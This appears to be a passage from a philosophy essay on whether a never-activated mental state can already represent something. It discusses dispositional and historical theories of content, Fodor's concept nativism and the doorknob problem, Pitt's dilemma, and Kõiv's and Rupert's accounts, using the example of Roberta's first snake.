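Another proposal is that the relevant dispositions are Saul's dispositions in ideal conditions. Guardo points out that "ideal" can mean several things. If ideal conditions include an enlarged brain, we are no longer talking about Saul's actual dispositions. Similarly, a diamond cup would break easily if someone gave it the structure of glass, but that doesn't make the cup fragile. If ideal conditions include only a very long life and plenty of paper and pencils, some people will still make persistent mistakes. We could keep adjusting the conditions until all the answers were sums, but our only reason would be that "plus" means plus.

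Guardo rejects the objection that no reduction can meet this demand and that nobody asks chemists why water is H2O rather than something else. Chemists can answer that question, Guardo replies, because being H2O explains why water freezes at 0°C and becomes less dense as it does so. Neuroscientists can also give reasons for thinking that the neocortex stores general knowledge. For example, they can cite what happens to patients with damage there. A dispositional theorist should likewise be able to explain why Saul's sober dispositions make some answers correct, but Guardo doesn't think anyone has done so.

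The argument applies to M even if M would distinguish snakes from hoses perfectly in good light. M would respond one way at noon and another at dusk, and both are facts about Roberta today. Functions would provide a reason to favor the noon response if M had helped her ancestors mainly by responding to snakes in daylight. Handfield and Bird mention an evolutionary account as a possible answer to their own problem, but on such an account, dispositions no longer settle content without history.

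In 1983 David Lewis offered an answer that does not rely on history. He argued that adding is a more natural way of going on than quadding, which requires doing something different when the numbers get big, so people mean plus unless something about them favours quus. Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness could apply to both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another worry is that Saul seems to know what he means without working out which function is most natural.

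Both worries are weaker for M. Snakes form a biological kind, while snoses are an obviously invented category, and Roberta doesn't need to know what M is about for it to be about something. Naturalness would also favour a snake over its undetached parts. It is less clear that naturalness favours snakes over snake-shaped things, since shapes are fairly natural properties too.

### Used and unused states

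Much of this indeterminacy affects states that have been active as well as those that never have. Every snake that activates a herpetologist's concept SNAKE does so through her retina, and every one is also a collection of undetached snake parts. Even a thousand encounters can't settle whether the concept refers to snakes, patterns of retinal stimulation or undetached snake parts. Similarly, Saul has used "plus" since childhood, but his past answers can't rule out that he means quus. Guardo observes in *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning* that every dispositional analysis of meaning has to count some dispositions that have never shown themselves. For sums Saul has never done, his concept PLUS is in the same position as M.

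Past activation matters more for candidates that actual encounters can separate, such as H2O and XYZ, if history is allowed to count. It also tends to bring other connections. The herpetologist can recognise a snake by its tracks or its shed skin, and she draws conclusions about what it eats. These extra routes count against the retinal pattern as the content, and her inferences help to distinguish her concept from others that snakes would activate. M has few such connections. But the difference lies in the connections, which activation doesn't guarantee. A simple reflex state might be active every day and still have only one route. An accountant may never have thought of the number 48,317, but her thought of it would be tied to the rest of her arithmetic from the start.

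Dispositional accounts also have difficulty saying what counts as the same state. Lane argues in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* that they take for granted which signs belong to the same type. To say that snakes would activate M, we have to say which brain events would count as activations of M. For a state that has been used, we can at least start by asking what past events have in common, but for M we have only its place in the brain and its connections.

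Warren's stability condition makes this more pressing. It concerns what would happen over many attempts, but Roberta's first snake might change M. She might learn to ignore harmless snakes, or become so frightened that anything long and thin activated M. Her hundredth response would then reflect the dispositions she had acquired, which need not be the ones she has now. Saul's concept can change with practice too, but he has already done thousands of sums, so one more is unlikely to change it much. To find out what M is about before Roberta meets her first snake, we may have to consider only how she would respond to that snake, and a single response can't show which of her responses are stable.

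## What is present before a concept is first triggered

Roberta's story began with M already in her brain and connected to her eyes. Suppose instead that she has no state that would respond to snakes yet, but that her first good look at a snake would cause such a state to form. This Roberta would be hard to tell from the original, since both would soon be thinking about snakes. But only the original Roberta has a state that could be about snakes before she sees any. Fodor, who argued that people don't learn most of their concepts, defended a version of each story at different times.

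### The argument against learning

Fodor made the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and developed it in 1981. *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002) retells his example, which is a common kind of psychological experiment. An experimenter shows a woman cards with coloured shapes and asks her which are "flurg", an invented word. She guesses, and he tells her whether she is right. At first she thinks "flurg" means circular, but he rejects a red circle and accepts a green square. Eventually she decides it means green, and she sorts the rest of the cards correctly.

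She has learned what "flurg" means, but she already had the concept GREEN. To succeed, she had to suppose that the flurg cards were the green ones and notice which cards were green, and she needed GREEN for both.

Concepts with parts are different. If "flurg" had meant green triangle, she could have put GREEN and TRIANGLE together while forming her hypothesis. In outline, the argument is:

1. Miracles and futuristic science aside, every concept is either learned or innate.
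2. People learn concepts only by testing hypotheses.
3. Testing hypotheses can produce a new concept only if the concept has parts.
4. Most concepts that we express with a single word have no parts.
5. So most of these concepts are innate.

Fodor defended the fourth premise by arguing that definitions of ordinary words fail. One might define painting something as covering it with paint. But an exploding paint factory covers the bystanders with paint without painting them. If we add that a person must do the covering, the definition still wrongly includes someone who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers her shoes. If we add that she must do it on purpose, it still wrongly includes Michelangelo, who deliberately covered the Sistine Chapel's ceiling with paint but was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling.

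Fodor also denied that concepts are prototypes (descriptions of typical examples), because prototypes don't combine in the way concepts do. For example, a typical pet is a dog or a cat and a typical fish is something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish.

The fourth premise is plausible for SNAKE. Roberta could combine LONG, LEGLESS and ANIMAL, which she already uses, but the resulting concept would also apply to legless lizards.

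The conclusion is hard to believe because so many concepts would have to be innate. Laurence and Margolis cite an estimate that adults know at least 60,000 words, and Gross and Rey mention figures of up to 250,000. The innate stock would also have to include concepts for words that nobody has invented yet. Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated carburetors. Gross and Rey reply that natural selection need not have favoured each concept separately. They compare concepts to antibodies, which, according to the immunologist Niels Jerne, are in some sense available in the body before it meets the substances that trigger them.

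Laurence and Margolis think that the objection from evolution misses the point, because even if Fodor's conclusion is false, we still need to know which premise is wrong. They don't think it helps much to reject the second premise either. The imagination, as Hume describes it, could put together a fiery dragon without testing any hypothesis, but it would still be building a complex concept from simpler ones. Fodor could therefore replace "learned" with "built from simpler concepts" and reach the same conclusion. Laurence and Margolis think his mistake is to assume that people can't learn a concept that has no parts.

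### Three ways to have a concept

Calling a concept innate does not settle whether it is already in a person's mind. Gross and Rey distinguish three ways to have a concept:

- Activated: the person has a symbol with the relevant content, and it has been active in some mental process.
- Lying in wait: the person has a symbol with that content, but it has never been active.
- Expressible: the person could express the content by combining symbols that she has, whether or not they have been active.

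A concept that has not yet been triggered is like the Q key on a typewriter whose owner has often pressed E but never Q. The E key is like an activated concept. The typewriter has no key for "quiz", but it can type the word.

According to Gross and Rey, Fodor's 1975 argument shows only that people can't learn a concept by testing hypotheses unless they could already express its content. Fodor could allow that many of a baby's concepts have never been active. But a concept without parts can't be built from other symbols. So if SNAKE has no parts and has never been active, Roberta can have it only if the symbol itself is already present in her mind.

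On this version of Fodor's view, M is already SNAKE, and the first snake merely activates it. *Fodor and the innateness of all (basic) concepts* (2017) describes triggering this way, as something that happens to concepts "innately available to the learner". But Gross and Rey note that some of Fodor's wording suggests triggering can also give someone a concept she did not already have.

The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children can gain new concepts by first learning symbols as placeholders and gradually working out how they fit together. *Innate and Learned* (2014) replies that we probably can't infer what children were already able to express from when they show that they have a concept. A girl who starts using a concept at the age of four may have just acquired it or just activated it.

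Gross and Rey suggest that a concept could be both innate and learned. It would be innate because nobody can build it out of experience, and learned because people activate it when they try to explain their experience. On this view, learning would select from concepts that were already present but not yet activated.

### Doorknobs and giraffes

If a concept's trigger is only a cause and not evidence, it could be anything. *Fodor on concepts* (2013) describes hypothetical triggers as specific as seeing a certain thing right after birth, or while in one's mother's arms. In 2008 Fodor wrote that someone might acquire a concept from surgery, a pill or a bang on the head. But people usually get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs. This would make sense if they learned the concept, because doorknobs are a good source of evidence about doorknobs. If triggering is mere causation, the match looks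 like a coincidence. Fodor called this the doorknob/DOORKNOB problem.

The problem is much less serious if triggering only activates a concept that is already there. On a dispositional account, DOORKNOB is about doorknobs because doorknobs would activate it. If giraffes activated it in the right way instead, it would be GIRAFFE. But if triggering creates the concept, what caused it to exist is a separate question from what it is about. A bang on the head could leave someone with a state that only doorknobs would activate, so we need to explain why people usually acquire the concept from doorknobs.

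Cowie (1998), in *Mad Dog Nativism*, draws a similar distinction between explaining what a concept refers to and explaining how someone acquires it. She argues that Fodor can use this distinction to answer earlier objections to his theory of reference, but that similar objections defeat his account of acquisition.

Fodor's own answer, in *Concepts* (1998), was about doorknobs rather than minds. As Gross and Rey explain it, he held that being a doorknob is just being the kind of thing that people generalise to after seeing typical doorknobs. Some philosophers similarly say that being red is looking red to ordinary people in ordinary light. On Fodor's view, what counts as a doorknob depends on how people's minds respond to typical doorknobs, so it is no coincidence that typical doorknobs give people the concept DOORKNOB.

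This account seems circular, as Gross and Rey point out, citing a later book by Cowie. DOORKNOB is about the things it is "locked" to (Fodor's word for the connection that fixes content), but those things seem to be doorknobs only because the concept is locked to them. Fodor replied that psychologists can describe many prototypes without using the concepts they trigger. For instance, we could describe a typical doorknob as a rounded thing at hand height that people turn to open a door. This gives the account an independent starting point, and what people generalise to from there is an empirical question.

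Fodor's answer about doorknobs works less well for snakes, since an animal could be a snake even if there were no people to generalise about it. Fodor accepted that some concepts, such as WATER and GOLD, are about natural kinds that don't depend on our minds. But he thought people treated these kinds as natural kinds only once they had science. If his answer about doorknobs also covers Roberta, M might be about whatever people find snakelike, including legless lizards.

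Young children seem to consider more than appearance when they judge what a thing is. Laurence and Margolis describe an experiment by Gelman and Wellman (1991) in which four- and five-year-olds imagined removing either a dog's fur or its blood and bones. For the dog and similar items, the children were more likely to say that removing the insides would change what the thing was or what it could do than to say this about removing the outside.

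### From innate concepts to innate mechanisms

In 1998 Fodor gave up the assumption that every concept is either learned or innate. Laurence and Margolis mention Jerry Samet's earlier comparison with colds, which people catch without learning them or having them innately. Fodor suggested that the nativism his theory required was "perhaps not one of concepts but of *mechanisms*".

Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, sets out his 2008 version in two stages:

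1. The person learns a stereotype, which is a statistical summary of her experience.
2. A process in the brain, which is not an inference, locks a new concept to the kind of thing that the stereotype describes.

On this view, according to Gross and Rey, the mechanisms are present before triggering, rather than the concepts. They suggest that 250,000 specialised mechanisms may seem even more extravagant than 250,000 innate concepts. Each mechanism would also have to favour one concept over many others that fitted the person's experience equally well. Every snake that Roberta sees is also a reptile and a "snaraffe", if we define that as either a snake that someone sees before the year 3000 or a giraffe that nobody sees before then. If her brain would lock the new concept to snakes rather than to reptiles or snaraffes, something in the mechanism must already favour snakes.

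We could still call the resulting concept innate if "innate" just means "not acquired by a psychological process". But a concept could be innate in this sense even if nothing with its content existed before its first trigger. A boy's beard, for example, isn't acquired by a psychological process, but he isn't born with one.

Other philosophers deny that people must acquire concepts either by testing hypotheses or by mere causation. Sterelny (1989), in *Fodor's nativism*, agrees with Fodor that people rarely acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but he thinks that the experiences that give people concepts are not arbitrary and that the mind processes them. He denies that acquiring a concept is "just switching on a little cognitive machine already there". Laurence and Margolis complain that unknown processes in the brain don't explain why people acquire the concepts they do.

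Antony compares two toddlers who bump their heads on a bunk bed. One acquires the concept BUMP by feeling the bump, while the other acquires it because the knock happens to jiggle the right part of the brain. The cause and the concept are the same in both cases, but only the first toddler's concept seems to be based on the experience. Antony agrees with Fodor that the first toddler did not reason her way to BUMP, since she would already have needed the concept to do so. But Antony doesn't think the experience merely caused the concept either, so she proposes a third kind of process, which she calls "intelligible-causal".

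She also doubts that Fodor can simply assume people learn stereotypes. Someone who forms a stereotype of doorknobs has to represent them as round, so Fodor must explain why people acquire the concept ROUND from round things. Roberta would likewise need to be able to represent a snake's shape and movement before she could form a stereotype of snakes.

Laurence and Margolis describe how a child could learn a concept without parts. When she sees an unfamiliar animal, she "releases a new mental representation" and connects information to it, starting with the animal's shape. She also assumes that animals of the same kind share some hidden nature. Together, the information and the assumption control what would later activate the representation, and on Fodor's own theory of content, what would activate it determines what it is about.

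On this account, the child needs only some general biases at first, not a separate mechanism for every concept. Barbara Landau's experiments provide some evidence for a bias towards shape. After seeing a U-shaped wooden object called "a dax", three-year-olds agreed that new objects of the same shape were daxes 95% of the time, compared with 60% for objects of other shapes.

In 2008 Fodor replied to proposals of this kind that someone who acquires one thing as a result of learning another hasn't necessarily learned the first. A child might learn what dogs look like and, as a result, acquire the concept DOG without learning it. Gross and Rey think this is partly a disagreement about what counts as learning. That disagreement makes little difference to whether Roberta already has SNAKE. If she would acquire it in the way that either Fodor's later account or Laurence and Margolis's describes,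 she doesn't have it yet.

### Roberta's first snake

An ordinary iron nail does not attract pins, but it would if someone magnetised it. So the nail has what philosophers call a second-order disposition, a disposition to acquire the disposition to attract pins. A magnet with no pins nearby has the first-order disposition, because it would attract pins if they were nearby, without any change in itself.

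The mental state M has a first-order disposition if snakes would activate it through connections that already exist. Roberta has a second-order disposition if a snake would cause her to form a state that snakes would then activate. A dispositional account of content requires the first-order disposition, because on that account a state is about whatever would activate that state itself.

Suppose Roberta lifts a plank one morning and finds a snake that arrived in a ship's cargo. On the activation reading, light from the snake reaches her eyes and the existing connections activate M. If the dispositional account is right and can exclude hoses from M's content, then M was already about snakes, and if a garden hose had activated M the night before, she would have mistaken it for a snake.

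On the acquisition reading, when Roberta lifts the plank, none of her states is yet about snakes. She may see that something long is moving, using states she has used many times before. Her brain then forms M and connects it to her visual system so that snakes would activate it from then on, and M becomes about snakes. If this happens quickly, she may think about snakes while the animal is still in front of her, but if she must first learn a stereotype, she may need to see several snakes before she can.

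The hose is a harder case on the acquisition reading. It might not start the process, and then Roberta wouldn't yet have a state with which to mistake it for a snake. But it might look enough like a snake to make her brain form M. On a purely dispositional account, M's content depends on what would activate it afterwards, not on what caused it to form. So if snakes would now activate M, and hoses would do so only because snakes would, the hose has given Roberta the concept SNAKE. If she applies it to the hose at once, her first thought about snakes is false. Prinz would deny that the hose gave her this concept, because on his theory a concept can't be about snakes unless a snake gave rise to it.

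It could be true on both readings that a snake would activate M, as Martin's dead wire example shows. The readings differ over whether the connections exist before the snake arrives. In principle, one could test this with a drug that stopped new connections from forming but left existing ones working. If Roberta took it before she lifted the plank, the snake would activate M on the activation reading but not on the acquisition reading.

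There could also be cases in between. Snakes might activate M one time in ten today and nine times in ten after she has seen a few. Then there may be no exact moment at which M becomes about snakes.

### What has the disposition?

Roberta has some disposition involving snakes on either reading. But if M is already about snakes, M must have a disposition of its own, and it is not obvious what M is if it has never been active.

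The simplest possibility is that M is a group of neurons reserved for snakes. Like the Q key, the group exists and has its connections even though nothing has used it. One could identify it by its position in the brain and then ask what would activate it.

Another possibility is that Roberta has a supply of blank symbols. The new representation that the child releases in Laurence and Margolis's account might come from such a supply, though the account doesn't require it. Suppose M is the next blank. Roberta would use M for whichever new kind of thing she saw next, whether snakes or platypuses. Neither possibility depends on the other, so asymmetric dependence gives no reason to say that M is about snakes. Carey's placeholders are only partly blank, since children connect them to other symbols, but children can have them before they fully grasp the new concepts. So a vehicle can exist before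 it has its later content.

However, M might not need a vehicle of its own. Suppose nobody has ever played a certain chord on a piano. No part of the piano is reserved for that chord, and the strings it uses have all sounded in other chords, but the piano would produce it if someone pressed the right keys. Similarly, a snake might cause a new pattern of activity in neurons that Roberta uses every day to see ropes, branches and cats. Her existing neural connections could dispose her to enter that pattern. The activation reading requires that these connections could produce the pattern without first changing, but not that a group of neurons be dedicated to it.

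That can't be enough for a concept, because almost anything new Roberta sees would cause some new pattern. If it were enough, she would already have a concept for every unusual hat she might come across. If the pattern is SNAKE, a green snake at noon and a brown one in the evening should both produce it, or something close to it, while ropes should usually produce something else. Roberta should also be ready to reason with it. If one snake bit her, for example, she should be warier of the next. All of this could be true of her before she saw any snakes. If it became true only after seeing some snakes had changed her connections, she would have acquired SNAKE from them.

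The problem Lane raised about which brain events would count as activations of M is worse for a pattern that has never occurred, because it has no place of its own in the brain. If we define M as the pattern that snakes would cause, then snakes would trivially activate M. We could instead identify M by the effects it would have, such as turning Roberta's attention to the animal and making her step back. We can then ask whether snakes, and not hats or platypuses, would cause the pattern with these effects.

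## Whether a never-triggered concept can have externally fixed content

Suppose a mental state M and its connections have been in Roberta's brain since birth, so that her first encounter with a snake will only activate M. A dispositional theorist says that M is already about snakes, and that this depends on how M is related to animals outside her. Pitt argued in 2000 that these two claims are inconsistent. He thinks that if a state is innate and has content, its content can't depend on the outside world in the way externalists claim.

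### Pitt's dilemma

"Semantic Nativism" is Pitt's name for the view that some innate states have the kind of content that concepts have. A nativist can allow that a mind needs experience before it starts thinking, so the view doesn't require babies to think in the womb. Pitt's question therefore applies to dormant states like M.

Against a historical account his argument is short. If content comes from past encounters, a state without any has no content. A dispositional account seems to escape, because a law can connect M with snakes that Roberta has never met. Pitt's dilemma is supposed to show that it doesn't escape. Applied to M, it runs as follows:

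1. If SNAKE is innate in Roberta, then M represents snakes before any snake has affected her.
2. Either what is in Roberta's head is enough for M to represent snakes, or it isn't.
3. If it is enough, then anyone with an exactly similar head has a state that represents snakes, whatever their surroundings. Externalism is then false of M.
4. If it isn't enough, then M at best implements a content without representing it.
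5. A state that only implements a content is not a concept.
6. So either externalism is false of M, or SNAKE is not innate in Roberta.

The third premise relies on the externalist claim that physical duplicates can differ in content. Pitt also rules out a compromise on which M represents something but nothing in particular, because he thinks that makes no sense.

The fourth premise uses a distinction Pitt takes from Fodor, between implementing a function and representing it. Kepler's laws assign a path to each planet, so they can be treated as a function from planets to paths. Mars implements this function because it follows the path the laws assign to it. But Mars doesn't represent the laws, because it has no view about orbits that could be right or wrong. Kepler's mind represented the laws without implementing them. So implementing a function is neither sufficient nor necessary for representing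 it.

If a snake would activate a never-triggered mental state M and a parrot wouldn't, M behaves in accordance with a function that sorts snakes from other things. But M might be like Mars, which orbits in accordance with a function without representing anything. Something more has to be true of M for it to represent snakes.

That much is right, but every theory of content is meant to solve this problem. Appeals to asymmetric dependence and to biological functions are both attempts to say what more is needed. If they fail, they also leave the content of the herpetologist's well-used concept unexplained.

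### What the second horn assumes

A newborn girl whose older sister already has a child is an aunt from birth, without having done anything to become one. Her being an aunt depends on her family and not just on her body, since an exact copy of her might have no brothers or sisters.

Content could work the same way. What is in Roberta's head may not be enough to make M about snakes, but the laws connecting M with snakes, or the lives of her ancestors, might supply the rest. Pitt needs a further premise to get from "not enough for representation" to "at best implementation".

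The step would also deprive active thoughts of content. Suppose Oscar1 is drinking a glass of water and thinking about it. Externalists hold that what is in his head isn't enough to make his thought about H2O, because what is in Oscar2's head is the same. If it followed that Oscar1 had only the implementation of a thought, his thought would represent nothing either, and externalism would imply that nobody has ever represented anything. Pitt doesn't draw this conclusion, and it would have nothing to do with innateness.

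Pitt could answer that Oscar1's past contact with H2O supplies the part of the content that his head doesn't, whereas M has had no contact with anything. This is correct against a historical account, but Pitt had already dealt with historical accounts without needing the dilemma. On a dispositional account, M's content is complete without any contact with a snake. So the second horn works only if actual contact alone can supply what the head doesn't, which a dispositional theorist denies.

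Pitt might instead rely on what "innate" means. On the weaker of the two definitions he considers, a state is innate if it can occur without experience having caused it. On the stronger one, it must be able to occur even if there are no conditions in which experience would cause it. Only the stronger definition immediately excludes the dispositional account, which gives M content only if snakes would activate it. Pitt says that his dilemma works on either definition, but on the weaker one the second horn still needs its missing premise. That premise seems to come from the claim in his conclusion that the states nativists care about must be "inherent in a world-independent mind".

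In a footnote, Pitt sets teleological theories aside because, he says, his problem concerns what is in the head, not how it got there. But these theories best fit the comparison with the newborn aunt. If M has a function because snakes killed some of Roberta's ancestors' neighbours, then M's content depends on events outside her head that ended before she was born.

Kõiv (2021), in *The Content and Implications of Nativist Claims*, explains why Pitt's conclusion is tempting. Before she came across his paper, she had set out to defend a similar thesis, but then noticed that she was relying on an everyday assumption that whatever is innate must be determined from the inside. In her view, a claim that a concept is innate is about how someone comes to have it, while a theory of content is about what having it consists in, so the first doesn't settle the second. Cowie had already used this distinction,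 along with one between historicist and counterfactual theories of reference, to show how Fodor could answer earlier objections, although she rejected his nativism.

The first horn is stronger. As Aydede pointed out, a purely dispositional account gives physical duplicates the same content, so Pitt would say it isn't externalist. Whether this matters depends on one's reasons for being an externalist. M's content can consist in a relation to snakes even if every duplicate of Roberta has a state that stands in that relation, just as the solubility of salt concerns water even though every similar crystal has it. But anyone convinced by Twin Earth needs an account that lets duplicates differ in content, and M's dispositions alone don't provide one.

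### Three ways out

Pitt considers three positions that would let an externalist keep something innate, and argues that each costs too much.

The first is to say that only narrow content is innate. Physical duplicates are supposed to share narrow content but can differ in wide content. Pitt finds two notions of narrow content in the literature. On one, when Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta without knowing who she is, the narrow content of his desire is that he marry Jocasta and the wide content is that he marry his mother. Pitt thinks the original dilemma applies to this kind of narrow content. On the other, nobody can state a narrow content in words, because it isn't about anything until one adds an environment. It is more like a rule. The Oscars' WATER would share a rule that yields H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. M might have a rule that yields snakes here and some unrelated but similar-looking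 animal on another planet.

Pitt doubts that nativists would accept this. In 1983 Fodor said what is innate must be something a person could know or believe. He had in mind Chomsky's explanation of how children learn language, in which innate knowledge and experience interact because of their contents. A rule for getting from environments to contents isn't something a child could believe.

Pitt also asks what in the brain makes the rule true of M. He thinks the most likely answer is M's computational role, meaning its causal connections to the senses and to other mental states. He then poses a second dilemma. If the role isn't sufficient for narrow content, M again only implements a content. If it is, the theorist has to say which connections count.

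If they all count, then every new concept changes the content of every innate one, and a child might lose the innate concept GRAMMATICAL by acquiring DOG. Two people also couldn't share any innate concept unless they shared all of them. If people build their other concepts from the innate ones, someone who lacked just one of your technical concepts of grammar couldn't agree with you that Madonna can't dance.

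If instead only some connections count, Pitt thinks the theorist needs to distinguish analytic inferences, which hold because of meaning, from synthetic ones, which depend on further facts. Inferring that a snake is an animal might be analytic, but inferring that it is probably under the woodpile is not. Quine argued that no such objective distinction exists, and Pitt expects many philosophers to agree, though he names several who don't.

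Georges Rey suggested in reply, as Pitt reports, that a theory of content needs only the rule, not an account of how the brain carries it out. Pitt answers that a nativist does need that account, because nativism is a claim about what is in the brain. Both points seem right, but they don't show that content changes whenever the connections do. Salt and sugar are both soluble, although they dissolve for different reasons. Similarly, learning about platypuses might alter some of M's connections without changing the fact that snakes would activate M on Earth. A dispositional theorist could therefore say that M keeps its narrow content. She would still have to say which changes in M's dispositions do affect that content, which is no easier than deciding which of Saul's dispositions determine what he means by "plus".

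The second solution is a hybrid view: internal facts may fix the content of a few innate concepts, such as NOUN, AND and OBJECT, while externalism is true of all the others. Pitt notes that Fodor couldn't have accepted this in 1981, when he held that all the concepts we express with single words are innate, but a more moderate nativist could.

Pitt calls the division ad hoc because he thinks he can construct a case like Burge's for any concept on the innate list. In one case, a man believes that only words for concrete objects are nouns, so he counts "table" but not "justice". He seems to have our concept NOUN and a mistaken belief about it. His physical twin lives in a community where people use "noun" only for words for concrete objects. The twin's belief is true, so he seems to have a different concept. Pitt gives a similar case for AND, in which someone thinks that "p and q" means that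 p happened before q. Anyone persuaded by Burge's arthritis case should be persuaded by these cases too.

However, Pitt's cases depend on speakers who use a public word and defer to their community about it. An infant who has the concept OBJECT has no word for it yet. Nobody on Roberta's island has ever mentioned snakes, so there is no usage for her to get wrong, and no second community whose usage could give her twin a different concept. So there may be reason to treat concepts that nobody has connected to language differently from ARTHRITIS. But this doesn't protect M from cases like Putnam's, in which a duplicate of Roberta lives on a planet with a different snakelike animal.

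The third option is to give up innate content and keep only innate vehicles. Roberta would have been born with M, but M would acquire content only later. Pitt wonders why philosophers should care about this any more than they care about the innate structure of the stomach. Innate vehicles would matter to philosophers if they limited what we can think. But Pitt says that if a concept has no parts, the shape of its vehicle sets no such limit, because any other symbol would do as well, just as people could have used the sound "snake" for trees.

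If some concepts do have parts, innate structure might limit which concepts a brain can form. For example, a motet is a kind of musical composition. If MOTET has COMPOSITION as a part, a brain that couldn't represent one category as falling under another couldn't form MOTET. But this argument again requires the analytic-synthetic distinction. Pitt adds in a footnote that Fodor told him he would settle for a philosophically uninteresting nativism.

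Pitt's comparison with words leaves out M's connections. Because of them, snakes would activate M and trees wouldn't, so Roberta couldn't start using it for trees tomorrow. A historical theorist can still say that M has no content before a snake first activates it, but a dispositional theorist has to say that a vehicle with these connections already has content. For her, innate vehicles without content would have to be something like the blank symbols available for whatever new kind of thing turns up.

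### Nine combinations

Pitt treats "innate" and "externalist" as if each term covered one kind of view. Kõiv distinguishes three notions of innateness that she thinks cognitive scientists use and three causal theories of content, then compares each notion with each theory.

On the first notion, which she calls primitivism, a concept is innate if a person doesn't acquire it by processing information. She might acquire it as her brain matures, or because a stimulus triggers it. Khalidi, in *Innate Cognitive Capacities*, objects that Cowie's and Richard Samuels's versions of primitivism count too many traits as innate. A stroke can cause language problems and brain surgery can change social behaviour, and psychology can't fully explain how the person acquired either condition, but nobody would call them innate. Samuels anticipated such cases, including an imaginary pill that teaches people Latin,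 and required that an innate trait be one the person would acquire in the normal course of events. Khalidi replies that some adolescent depression has a partly chemical explanation and arises in arguably normal lives, but isn't innate.

Khalidi's own notion is the second. Khalidi (2009), in *Should we eliminate the innate?*, says that a cognitive capacity is innate to the extent that an input much poorer than the capacity itself would trigger it, meaning cause it to be acquired. If young birds that have never heard their species' song grow up to sing it, some aspect of the song is innate in them. They may also need a certain level of testosterone, but this doesn't make the song less innate, because testosterone carries no information about the tune. SNAKE would be highly innate in Roberta if one glimpse of a tail would give her a concept that distinguished cobras from eels, and much less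 innate if she needed to see a hundred snakes and be given a lot of teaching.

On the third notion, a concept is innate if no environmental stimulus causes the person to acquire it. This is the strictest of the three, since the other two allow a snake to trigger an innate concept.

The three causal theories are the dispositional, historical and acquisition accounts. The acquisition account says that a concept is about whatever caused the person to acquire it. Prinz's requirement of an "incipient cause" falls under the acquisition account. The table gives Kõiv's results.

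| Theory of content | Innate: not acquired by processing information | Innate: acquired even from impoverished input | Innate: no stimulus causes its acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Historical | Consistent, unless the history has to involve learning | Consistent | Consistent on some versions |
| Acquisition | Consistent, if a simple triggering device could fix the content | Consistent | Inconsistent |

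The one account that fails makes a concept's content depend on the stimulus that caused its acquisition, and a never-triggered concept has had no such stimulus.

The acquisition account also has some difficulty with the first notion of innateness. Whenever a snake causes Roberta to acquire a concept, a vertebrate does too, so something must explain why the concept is about snakes rather than vertebrates. Some philosophers think only her intention to pick out snakes could explain this, and having such an intention involves processing information. Kõiv replies that evolution might have produced a device that simply outputs SNAKE, not VERTEBRATE or a concept of one particular species, when a snake comes into view. She leaves it to scientists to determine whether such devices exist.

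### What keeps snakes connected to M

On a dispositional account, having SNAKE requires only a suitable sustaining mechanism, which is whatever in Roberta makes it true that snakes would activate M. Acquiring SNAKE is the process by which that mechanism comes to exist, so whether SNAKE can be innate depends on where the mechanism comes from.

Some mechanisms that connect concepts to things in the world consist of beliefs. A doctor's concept MEASLES is connected to measles partly by what she believes about rashes and fevers. She learned these beliefs from evidence, so she acquired the concept by processing information, and things in her environment caused her to acquire it. The concept therefore isn't innate on the first or third notion. It might still be innate on Khalidi's notion if she had a specialised way of learning that needed very little evidence.

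Other mechanisms consist of wiring. Suppose something in Roberta's visual system ensures that red things activate a state R. This mechanism probably developed as she grew, without any learning, so R can be about red things and be innate on the first two notions.

The third notion seems to cause a problem, because Roberta wouldn't have the mechanism R if nobody had fed her as a baby, so milk looks like an environmental cause of R. Kõiv answers that a cause has to make a difference compared with some relevant alternative. Scientists who ask whether a trait is innate want to know how it develops in normal environments, which don't include starvation. If Roberta would have developed R in nearly any environment where she stayed healthy, no particular stimulus caused it.

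M fits the second model as long as it belongs to a fast visual system. But if a guide's whispered warning would also activate M, its mechanism includes beliefs as well. Roberta could have been born with the connection from her eyes to M, but it is implausible that she was born with beliefs about guides. So the features that would make M a full concept also make it harder to regard the whole mechanism as innate.

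### Snakes, lizards and Rupert's ratio

Kõiv thinks a historical account need not conflict with the third notion of innateness. The two seem to conflict because, on a historical account, M can't be about snakes unless snakes have activated it, which suggests that snakes must have caused Roberta to have SNAKE. Kõiv replies that past encounters with snakes may be part of what having SNAKE consists in without being what caused Roberta to have it. Kõiv makes this point using Robert Rupert's best test theory, which works with frequencies.

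Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, compares how efficiently different natural kinds have activated a symbol. For each kind, one calculates a success rate:

success rate = (times members of the kind have activated this symbol) ÷ (times members of the kind have activated any symbol at all)

If horses have activated mental symbols in a man on 100 occasions, and HORSE was among those symbols on 99 of them, the success rate of horses for HORSE is 99%. A symbol is about the kind of thing with the highest success rate for it. The farmer's mistake therefore doesn't make C about horses. A horse activated C on a dark night, but most horses activate other symbols in him, so their success rate for C is low.

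The rate isn't the proportion of a symbol's activations that its object has caused. Rupert guesses that horses cause only about 5% of his thoughts of horses, since conversations and other thoughts cause most of them. The rate also handles some causes that are always present, such as a person's heart. The heart helps to cause every activation of every symbol, so its rate for any particular symbol is low.

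In Kõiv's example, Roberta has only one symbol, M. She has met 300 snakes and no lizards, and every snake has activated M. Kõiv then imagines two other lives for her. In one, she has the same genes but meets 300 lizards and 5 snakes. In the other, she meets 300 snakes and 5 lizards, but her genes make M respond only to lizards. Rupert counts the rate as zero when a kind has never activated any symbol, which gives the following results.

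| Life | Snakes met | Lizards met | Success rate of snakes for M | Success rate of lizards for M | M is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 300 | 0 | 300/300 = 100% | 0% | Snakes |
| Other surroundings | 5 | 300 | 5/5 = 100% | 0% | Snakes |
| Other genes | 300 | 5 | 0% | 5/5 = 100% | Lizards |

Changing the number of snakes in the surroundings from 300 to 5 doesn't change what M is about, but changing the genes does. Kõiv concludes that the genes, not the snakes, caused Roberta to have SNAKE, although she wouldn't have it unless snakes had activated M. So SNAKE can be innate even on the strictest notion of innateness.

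One objection is that M would not have been about snakes if Roberta had never met any. Kõiv denies that this is always the right comparison. On a historical account, she says, M would by definition lack a history with snakes if Roberta had never met any, so we learn nothing about causes from the comparison. If the comparison always counted, every historical theory would also become an acquisition theory.

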